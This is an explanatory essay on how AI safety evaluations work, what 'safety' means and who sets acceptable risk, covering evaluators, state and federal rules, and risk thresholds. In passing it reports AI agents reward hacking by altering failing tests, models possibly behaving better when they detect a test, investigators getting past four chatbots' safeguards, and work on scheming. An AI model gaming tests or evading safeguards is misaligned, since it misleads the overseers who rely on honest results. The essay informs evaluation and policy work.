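# What "safety" means in a safety evaluation of AI models, and how to tell whether the evaluation is worth having

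## What is a safety evaluation of an AI model, and who carries one out?

A safety evaluation is a structured attempt to find out whether an AI model, or the way people build and use it, poses a stated risk of harm. Risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The evaluations that matter most to policy are those of frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test these models before release, and specialist nonprofits, security firms and government bodies also test some of them. A developer may use the results to decide whether to release a model, who gets access to it and what restrictions to put on it.

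An evaluator has to settle early whether to test a model or a system. A model is the trained program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. A system is that model plus everything a product puts around it, such as standing instructions, filters, software tools and limits on who may use what. The same model can pose little risk as a plain chatbot and a good deal more once a company connects it to a web browser and lets it run code. Testing the whole system comes closer to real use, but the results become harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who works on AI evaluation, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each widening of scope, from model to system to several AI agents working together, adds sources of variance to the result. (An agent is a system that carries out a task over many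 steps with little human direction.)

### Four kinds of evaluation

People use "safety evaluation" for four activities: testing what a model can do, testing how it tends to behave, testing its safeguards, and reviewing the developer's practices. A good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

In a capability evaluation, the evaluator measures what a model can do by setting it tasks and grading the answers. Suppose the worry is that a chatbot could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two steps for turning that worry into a test. The evaluator first names an outcome that would matter, such as a model supplying technically sound protocols for making a dangerous agent, and then chooses something measurable to stand in for it, such as the model's score on virology questions. A test with fixed questions and a scoring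 rule is called a benchmark, and evaluators can use it to compare models.

Testing some capabilities requires human subjects. In an uplift study, researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare how well each group completes a task. CSET cites an early example, a January 2024 RAND study on planning biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect the outcome than access to a language model. That finding concerns the models of its time, but human subjects are still difficult to work with because their skill and mood vary and an evaluator cannot standardise them.

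Every capability result also depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to get the best performance a model can give. A model that fails a task when first asked may succeed with better instructions, extra software tools, or more attempts, and a version that the developer has not trained to refuse may succeed too. A low score alone therefore cannot show whether the model lacks the ability or nobody tried very hard to elicit it.

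A behavioural evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The evaluator builds a scenario in which the model could do something undesirable and counts how often it does. Many of these evaluations test for reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests that its program keeps failing. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company in Pittsburgh, reported hack rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for the five models with the lowest rates in its initial evaluations, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures come from a press release for the company's own product and cover only the scenarios that Gray Swan chose. A model might cheat more or less often on other kinds of work, and it might behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

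A safeguard evaluation measures how well a developer's protections, such as refusals, filters and access limits, keep people from using a capable model for harm. The usual method is red teaming, in which testers try to get past the protections as an attacker would, though CSET warns that people now use the term for a variety of exercises. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran a test of this sort in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that covert investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, randomly assigning two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. They ran into safeguards on all four platforms, then bypassed them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO agreed with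 Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among platforms. The exercise is good evidence that determined people could defeat these safeguards in spring 2026, but it does not show how often the safeguards fail.

A review of the developer's practices examines the company instead of the model. The reviewer reads policies, interviews staff and checks records, and may never use the model. For example, if a developer has promised to run a particular test before every release, the reviewer can pick a recent release and look for the test record, its date and the name of whoever approved the launch.

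Much of what the public learns about a new model's testing comes from its system card, a report that the developer publishes with the model and that includes safety test results. Developers sometimes give little detail about how they reached those results, according to NPR. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency "is quite poor overall right now".

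### The evaluators

Developers do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. They have the fullest access to the model and can act on a result at once. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes the work to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the release decision. But the developer also stands to lose from a bad result, which is the main reason for wanting someone else to test the model.

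Third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and the biology specialist SecureBio, are organisations outside both the developer and government. They can bring expertise that a developer lacks and think of attacks that its staff would not. But they depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, and the developer largely sets the terms. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before public release but gave it only four, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR, which reported the case, also describes a newer arrangement in which outside assessors work inside a developer with access much like an employee's.

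Government bodies are the remaining group. In the United States, the federal evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after public release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

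According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that CAISI can measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. The evaluations focus on national security, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Developers take part by consent. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' purposes and mentions no power to block the release of a model that does badly.

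CAISI's position has weakened since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. Testing may well continue, but outsiders cannot assess unpublished results. The centre also appears under another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which is an aggregator's page and not an official source.

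The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and works on testing methods. In October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). Like CAISI, it relies on developers' cooperation for access to models before release.

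### Duties to undergo evaluation

Whether a developer must let an outsider evaluate anything depends on where it does business, and in most places the answer is still no.

Illinois has gone furthest, by requiring independent audits of large frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have comparable frontier AI laws, but neither requires an independent audit,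 as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

The audit required in Illinois reviews a developer's practices, which is narrower than the phrase "AI safety audit" suggests. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual audit of the developer's compliance with the Act, together with an assessment of its internal controls for compliance. The Act deals with model testing through disclosure. Before deploying a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of the extent of "any involvement by third-party evaluators". On that wording, a developer that used no outside evaluators would only have to say so. NPR wrote in autumn 2026 that no law mandates third-party evaluations. That is consistent with the Illinois Act, as Skadden describes it, if "evaluations" means outside tests of models,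 but it leaves out the required audit.

California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026, and neither is a mandate, though both are easy to mistake for one. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. Under the enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework".

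Developers who volunteer for an audit gain only a modest legal benefit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have given developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that the injured party would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators dropped that provision. Its removal weakens the incentive to seek an assessment, but it also prevents developers from using a lenient one to gain that presumption.

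The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They must also meet independence standards and give the company a signed report, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet those duties. NPR summarises the Act as recommending, but not requiring, that large developers use third-party evaluators.

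Federal arrangements for evaluating AI models in the United States are so far voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they follow human intentions), to have an internal team check that monitoring, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put a board committee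 in charge of the whole process. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes, so each company can choose its own. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

### Completing an evaluation without learning about safety

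These duties and promises mostly concern whether an evaluation takes place, not whether it yields evidence about harm. An evaluator can complete every step of a plan without finding any such evidence. But some evaluations do provide it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

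The Illinois audit shows one way this could happen. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks compliance with the Act. If the framework contains weak tests and the developer runs them faithfully, the auditor could find full compliance, and the public would learn nothing new about what the model can do. A capability test can also be uninformative. An evaluator with four days and little elicitation may record a low score on a dangerous skill that the model has. A test can also overstate the danger. A model may answer every question about a pathogen correctly, but if the same facts are a short web search away, the high score does not show that the model makes an attacker more capable, as CSET cautions.

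The GAO's investigators ran into refusals and account suspensions before they got what they wanted. A tester with only an afternoon could have stopped there, recorded that the safeguards had worked, and still filled in every part of the required form.

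## What does it mean to call an AI system safe?

Safety engineers' standard definition of safety is a useful starting point for AI. ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, publish Guide 51 for the committees that write product standards. The first edition, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), replaces "unacceptable" with "not tolerable", but treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Ibrahim Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) adapts the older wording to AI by adding "caused by the use of AI".

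A product can be safe by this definition and still hurt someone. ISO and IEC note that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise standards writers to avoid the word where they can and name the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". This advice also works well for AI systems, because somebody could check the claim "this chatbot refuses 95% of requests for nerve-agent recipes on our test set" but not the claim "this chatbot is safe".

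### Filling in the definition

Nobody can test for "unacceptable risk of harm" as it stands. Before a hospital can test whether a chatbot is safe for answering patients' questions, someone has to decide whose harm matters, which harms count, what use of the chatbot to assume, and how much risk is too much.

The chatbot could harm patients who never use it as well as those who do. If the hospital also uses its summaries to decide who sees a doctor first, a patient who never typed a question could wait too long. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, criticises safety discussions for concentrating on direct users and neglecting other people affected by a system's decisions. It compares this to the disagreement over whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. ISO and IEC also want designers to identify vulnerable consumers,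 who face greater risk because of age, literacy or health. The hospital would therefore need to test the chatbot on questions from frightened and confused people as well as on clearly worded ones from clinicians.

Under the 2014 guide, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A wrong dose that makes a patient ill qualifies. If the chatbot gives curter answers to patients who write poor English, that counts as harm when some of them fall ill as a result, but not when they only feel insulted.

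People also confuse harm with the things that lead to it. ISO and IEC define a hazard as a potential source of harm. According to an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the group AIAAIC compared taxonomies of AI harm and found that one from Microsoft lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. An evaluator who counts missing fail-safes is counting hazards, and still does not know how often or how badly people get hurt.

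The same behaviour can be trivial in one use and serious in another. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Product standards therefore call for identifying both the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a patient might ask a hospital's chatbot about a neighbour's pills. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because, as Habli points out, their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. An organisation that does have a purpose in mind, such as a hospital, often lacks the access to the model and its training data that it would need to estimate the likelihood of harm. The developer has that access but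 does not know the hospital's patients, so neither can do the whole risk assessment alone.

We still need to define "unacceptable". The 1990 guide distinguishes evaluating risk from judging safety. Evaluating risk is the empirical work of estimating how probable and how large a harm is. Judging safety means deciding whether people should accept that risk, and the answer depends on the society concerned. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, to take part in that decision. A testing team can estimate the risk well without having the authority to declare a system safe.

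Large developers leave some of these gaps open. In a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), Google DeepMind argued that its models are safe because they lack the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case does not formally define the "severe harm" it is meant to rule out. Its examples, such as persuasion and cyberoffence, are things a model might do rather than injuries people suffer. The reviewers would expect a medical safety case to name specific patient outcomes, and a car maker's to use a scale of injury severity. In a separate paper, DeepMind leaves the exact threshold for severe harm unspecified and argues that society should set it.

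DeepMind has a point, since Guide 51 also ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. But society has not set a threshold, and DeepMind is testing its models now. Without at least a provisional threshold, nobody can say which test result would count against the safety case.

People disagree about whether anything can be safe without a standard it could fail. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, objects with the example of a metal rod in a car that meets a safety standard. The car would be exactly as safe with the same rod if nobody had written the standard. That seems right, but the commenter adds that it would be foolish to use the rod without the standard. This second point matters more for evaluation, because even if a system may be safe without a definition of "safe", an evaluator needs one before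 they can show that it is.

### Which harms count

Researchers, companies and governments disagree most about which harms belong on the list. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the disagreement with an idea from psychology. In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam observed that harm-related concepts tend to widen over time, which he called concept creep. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children against someone weaker. It later came to include milder acts, such as one-off or unintentional ones, and different kinds of act, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online. Haslam calls the first change vertical creep and the second horizontal creep.

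Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded from the engineers' baseline of health, property and the environment, both vertically, to less severe harms, and horizontally, to new kinds of harm. It now often covers anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots, where safety engineers used to stop at trauma and other severe psychological injury. It has also come to include systemic injustices, such as discrimination in hiring and the erosion of democratic institutions, and existential risk, the possibility that a very advanced AI system escapes human control and causes extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. They attribute much of this expansion to the technology, because AI can act as a teenager's companion or screen a million job applicants, which a conventional control system in a power plant could not do.

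Fearnley and Habli's evidence consists of quotations from governments, institutes and researchers. The quotations show that people use the word "safety" in these wider ways, but not how common each use is. The baseline definition is also less settled than their argument requires. The 1990 edition of Guide 51 did not mention damage to the environment in its definition of harm, but the 2014 edition does. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and a pioneer of system safety, defines safety much more broadly in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, as the absence of losses, including a failed mission or a damaged reputation. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that their definition is a dominant one in the field, not the only one.

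A further objection to Fearnley and Habli's treatment of existential risk is that everyone's death would be damage to people's health, so even the oldest version of Guide 51 covers extinction. They reply, in effect, that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which Guide 51 does not mention. That is true of those losses, but extinction itself is unusual in its scale and in how hard its probability is to estimate.

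Fearnley and Habli list good and bad effects of the creep but decline to say whether it is good or bad overall. A wider concept leads developers to state which harms they have considered and why, but the word "safety" may stop meaning much. They quote John Tasioulas, then director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that governments had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar complaint by imagining that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. A vague concept also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which is known as safetywashing.

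Many people in the field nonetheless use a wide definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety researchers constantly describe their subject as preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, without restricting the kind of harm. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the UK government for an "expansive" definition reflecting the variety of harms already arising. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House science official Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

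The best argument for the wide view is that some harms occur without misuse or malfunction. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* compares them to climate change, which fossil fuels cause while working as intended. If several banks use the same model to score loans and it gives the same neighbourhoods low scores, the harm may involve neither an attacker nor an error. An evaluator who looks only for misuse and accidents will miss such harms.

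A long list of harms is difficult to use. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) sorts harms into nine types, including physical, psychological, and financial and business harm. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), which describes a tool for moderating AI behaviour, lists death first among its harmful effects and passing emotions, such as frustration, third. It is reasonable to record both, but if an evaluator adds them up without weighting them for severity, a model that irritates many users can score worse than one that occasionally helps to kill somebody.

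*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham, Habli and six others, 2025) proposes a compromise that adds psychological harms to the engineers' list but leaves systemic harms off, because they present intractable practical problems for current safety methods. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the limits of current methods give no reason to think that systemic harms are smaller or less real. A safety team that adopts the compromise should say that it has not looked for systemic harms, and someone else should look for them.

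Governments have narrowed what they mean by AI safety. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that its work would cover social harms, such as bias and misinformation, as well as the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee (Kyle, 2025) lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

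In his statement to Parliament, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities that the staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also insisted that the focus had been on security from the start. Both claims are hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, and Fortune (2025) noted that the institute had explicitly addressed societal issues such as the manipulation of public opinion. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle answered that other parts of his department deal with bias, through a challenge fund for technical and social remedies and work on AI assurance. As he describes them, neither is a programme for testing frontier models.

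The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

A government body has good reasons to narrow its work, since it has limited staff and can draw on classified expertise about weapons that no university has. But "narrow" can mean two different things. People who worry mainly about catastrophe would include loss of control over an AI system and leave out fraud. The British remit includes fraud, which is seldom a catastrophe, though Kyle's letter also mentions risks from the models themselves. Lutnick's word "demonstrable" could exclude the more speculative dangers that concern existential risk researchers.

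| Reading of "safety" | What an evaluator would test | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering (Guide 51) | Injury, illness and damage to property or the environment, from a stated use and its foreseeable misuse | Discrimination, misinformation and milder distress, unless they lead to injury or damage |
| Wide | All of the above, plus unfair decisions, emotional dependence and effects on public debate | Little in principle, but in practice whatever the evaluator has no method for |
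| Catastrophic | Help with mass-casualty weapons, large cyber-attacks, loss of human control | Everyday errors, including ones that kill a single person |
| Security and crime (UK since 2025) | Help with weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | Bias and freedom of speech, and most accidents in ordinary use |

A companion chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager to self-harm is unsafe under the engineering and wide readings. An evaluator using either of the narrow readings could finish every planned test and report good results without testing for this behavior.

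### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Even when people agree on a list of harms, it is unclear what kind of thing can be safe. Some researchers think the phrase "a safe model", which companies and journalists often use, makes little sense. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about a model's safety without specifying where and how people will use the model.

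Narayanan and Kapoor start with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email's text may be ordinary, perhaps a reminder about a project deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A developer who wanted to guarantee that a model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

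Their example from biology holds up less well now. They wrote in March 2024 that the information a bioterrorist would want was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, culturing cells and spreading the result. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have since said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. But the point about context still holds. Most of an attacker's questions would be general ones about synthetic biology, and a model cannot easily distinguish the attacker from a student.

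*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same observation, that a query can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. It proposes giving sensitive answers only to users whose identity and purpose the provider has verified. This check would be part of the service around the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their claim mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong in any context, and that developers should train models to refuse those requests. They would still have testers use red teaming, but to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do rather than to find out whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer to that "is always yes".

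System safety engineers reached a similar position long before chatbots. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI and argues that no technical choice about a model or algorithm can make a system safe by itself, because safety comes from how the technology, its users and the institutions around them work together. The standard example is a piece of navigation software that worked well in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, and the first Ariane 5 exploded. An inspector who checked the software alone against the Ariane 4 requirements would have had no reason to reject it.

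In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in practice. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is sound advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of it in their own exceptions, but it does not quite answer their claim that safety depends on more than the model. Even if the best way to make a boiler safer is to fit a better valve, its safety still depends on the pressure, the pipes and the operator.

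A more serious reply to the claim that safety depends on context is that some capabilities are dangerous in nearly any context. One example is the ability to guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. If a developer releases the weights of a model with this ability, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, it can no longer choose the users or keep the filters in place. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that, above some level of capability, such a release would raise expected deaths, mostly through rare but enormous events. The role of context then offers little reassurance, because the model will end up being used in every context, including the most dangerous one.

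Even this danger depends partly on conditions outside the model. The same essay acknowledges that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders would reduce the risk. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours controls on DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and restricted materials partly because they can work even when the safeguards on models let some misuse through.

In engineering terms, a model can be a hazard, but the risk also depends on who is exposed to it, whether something sets it off, and whether people can avoid or limit the damage. Testing a model alone can reveal hazards, and a severe one may be enough to call the release unsafe if anyone can obtain the model. But passing tests for a list of hazards does not show that a hospital's chatbot is safe for its patients, because the hospital might connect it to the wrong records or assign nobody to read its urgent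 messages.

### Reliable, secure, aligned and incapable

Evaluators often measure some other property and report it as safety. Four are especially easy to confuse with it.

A reliable system consistently does what its designers specified, but it can still be unsafe. A chemical plant can produce its chemical on schedule for years while poisoning the river beside it. A system can also be unreliable and do almost no harm, like a chatbot that keeps getting film trivia wrong. The NSF workshop report notes that "safety" in generative AI can mean the absence of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. That is a reasonable thing to measure in some uses, such as medical advice, where reliability and safety overlap. But a model that hallucinates less when helping with weapons is more dangerous, because it gives an attacker fewer false instructions.

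Security deals with intentional harm. Habli calls an unintended harm a safety accident and a malicious one a security event, although Leveson counts both as safety losses. If the hospital's chatbot resists every attack but recommends ten times the correct dose, it is secure but unsafe. A program that identifies birds from photographs may be easy to hack and still be safe enough for its purpose, as long as hacking it doesn't give an intruder access to anything else.

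An aligned model follows human intentions, but this definition doesn't specify whose intentions or what they are. A model can therefore be aligned but unsafe. For example, it might write a phishing email at its user's request, without breaking any of its developer's rules, and a stranger might lose her savings. A misaligned model can also be harmless in some settings. A coding agent that cheats by rewriting its tests does little damage in a sealed practice environment where nobody uses its output, though its developer would be unwise to let it work on a bank's software.

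Incapability is the kind of safety that comes closest to being a property of the model itself. If a model cannot help anyone make a virus, no change of user or setting will make it dangerous in that respect, unless someone retrains it or gives it tools that supply the missing skill. But a lack of ability can also hurt people, for example when a model fails to warn a hospital patient about a dangerous combination of drugs because it is too weak to recognise it. A highly capable model may be safe enough if the protections around it work.

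Developers used to argue that their models were safe because they weren't capable of helping someone make biological weapons. Evaluators could check that claim by trying as hard as they could to elicit the capability. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a newer claim, that filters block harmful answers and security stops extremists from stealing the model. According to the essay, the companies' claims to be secure against hacker groups are either absent or dubious. To check the newer claim, an evaluator has to attack the filters and inspect the security around the weights, because testing what the model knows about viruses doesn't show whether either safeguard works.

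## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Once a safety team has estimated a risk, somebody still has to decide whether it is too high. Industries with a long history of fatal accidents, such as nuclear power and chemicals, have worked out ways to do this, often using numbers. Most limits for AI models are not numerical, and the US government keeps its limit secret.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or a person will accept, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. The threshold should follow from the tolerance, so a company that picks a threshold is also guessing how much risk everyone else will accept.

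### How older industries set a limit

The simplest way to measure a risk is to multiply the severity of the harm by its probability. If a fault would injure ten people and has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in a given year, the expected harm is 0.1 injuries a year. Safety teams often do this roughly, with a grid that has severity along one side and probability along the other. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, uses such a grid, and the higher the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

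Engineers can also set a target failure rate for a single protective device. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the regulator will tolerate at most one explosion every 50,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02%. Engineers group these targets into four safety integrity levels. In Khlaaf and Myers West's table, a level 1 device may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and a level 4 device 0.001% to 0.01%. The tank's shut-off system needs level 3, which covers 0.01% to 0.1%. Engineers derive the target from the tolerable accident rate, so the plant cannot relax it just because good valves are hard to find.

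Even after meeting a limit, an operator under the rule known as ALARP must keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule owes much to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 English case about a coal mine. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. As rough boundaries, Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death as about the most that anyone should impose on a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator must show that further precautions would cost far more than they are worth.

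### Two systems with the same expected harm

Expected harm can hide the difference between a risk people would tolerate and one they would not. Two hypothetical AI systems illustrate this. The first suggests drug doses in hospitals that treat 2 million patients a year, and on average it causes one death a year. The second controls the chlorine at a waterworks that supplies 2 million people, and each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a failure that would kill 1,000 of them.

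Both systems have an expected harm of one death a year. Each patient and each water customer faces the same yearly risk of death, 1 in 2 million, which is below the British figure for a broadly acceptable risk. A regulator could well accept the dosing system once the hospitals had taken every reasonable precaution, but it would probably reject the waterworks controller. The Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The waterworks accident would have five times that probability and would kill 20 times as many people.

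One reason to treat them differently is that 1,000 deaths at once would overwhelm the city's hospitals and wipe out whole families. Another is that people can learn from small accidents. If the dosing system kills a patient, the hospital can investigate and fix the fault before the next death. The waterworks will probably have no such warning. If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, the controller has a 97% chance of running for 30 years without an accident. If the engineers were badly wrong and the risk is 1 in 100, the chance is still 74%. Thirty years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right.

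Even if the dosing system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, the comparison needs care, because a pharmacist who is used to catching doctors' slips may miss an error that no doctor would make. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. But if patients die less often with the system than without it, a regulator would need a strong reason to ignore that.

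People also disagree about how to add up harm. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, compared disabling one person for a year with disabling 365 people for one day each. The total is the same, but the first is worse under what he called an individual value system. A societal value system gives more attention to events with many victims. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that democratic governments use a mixture of the two. Governments cannot work out what the mixture should be by estimating the risk more accurately.

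### The limits that lawmakers and companies use for AI

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

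Nobody could apply that wording directly to a new model, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The legislators have said which harms matter, but the voluntary code of practice asks each developer to explain how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

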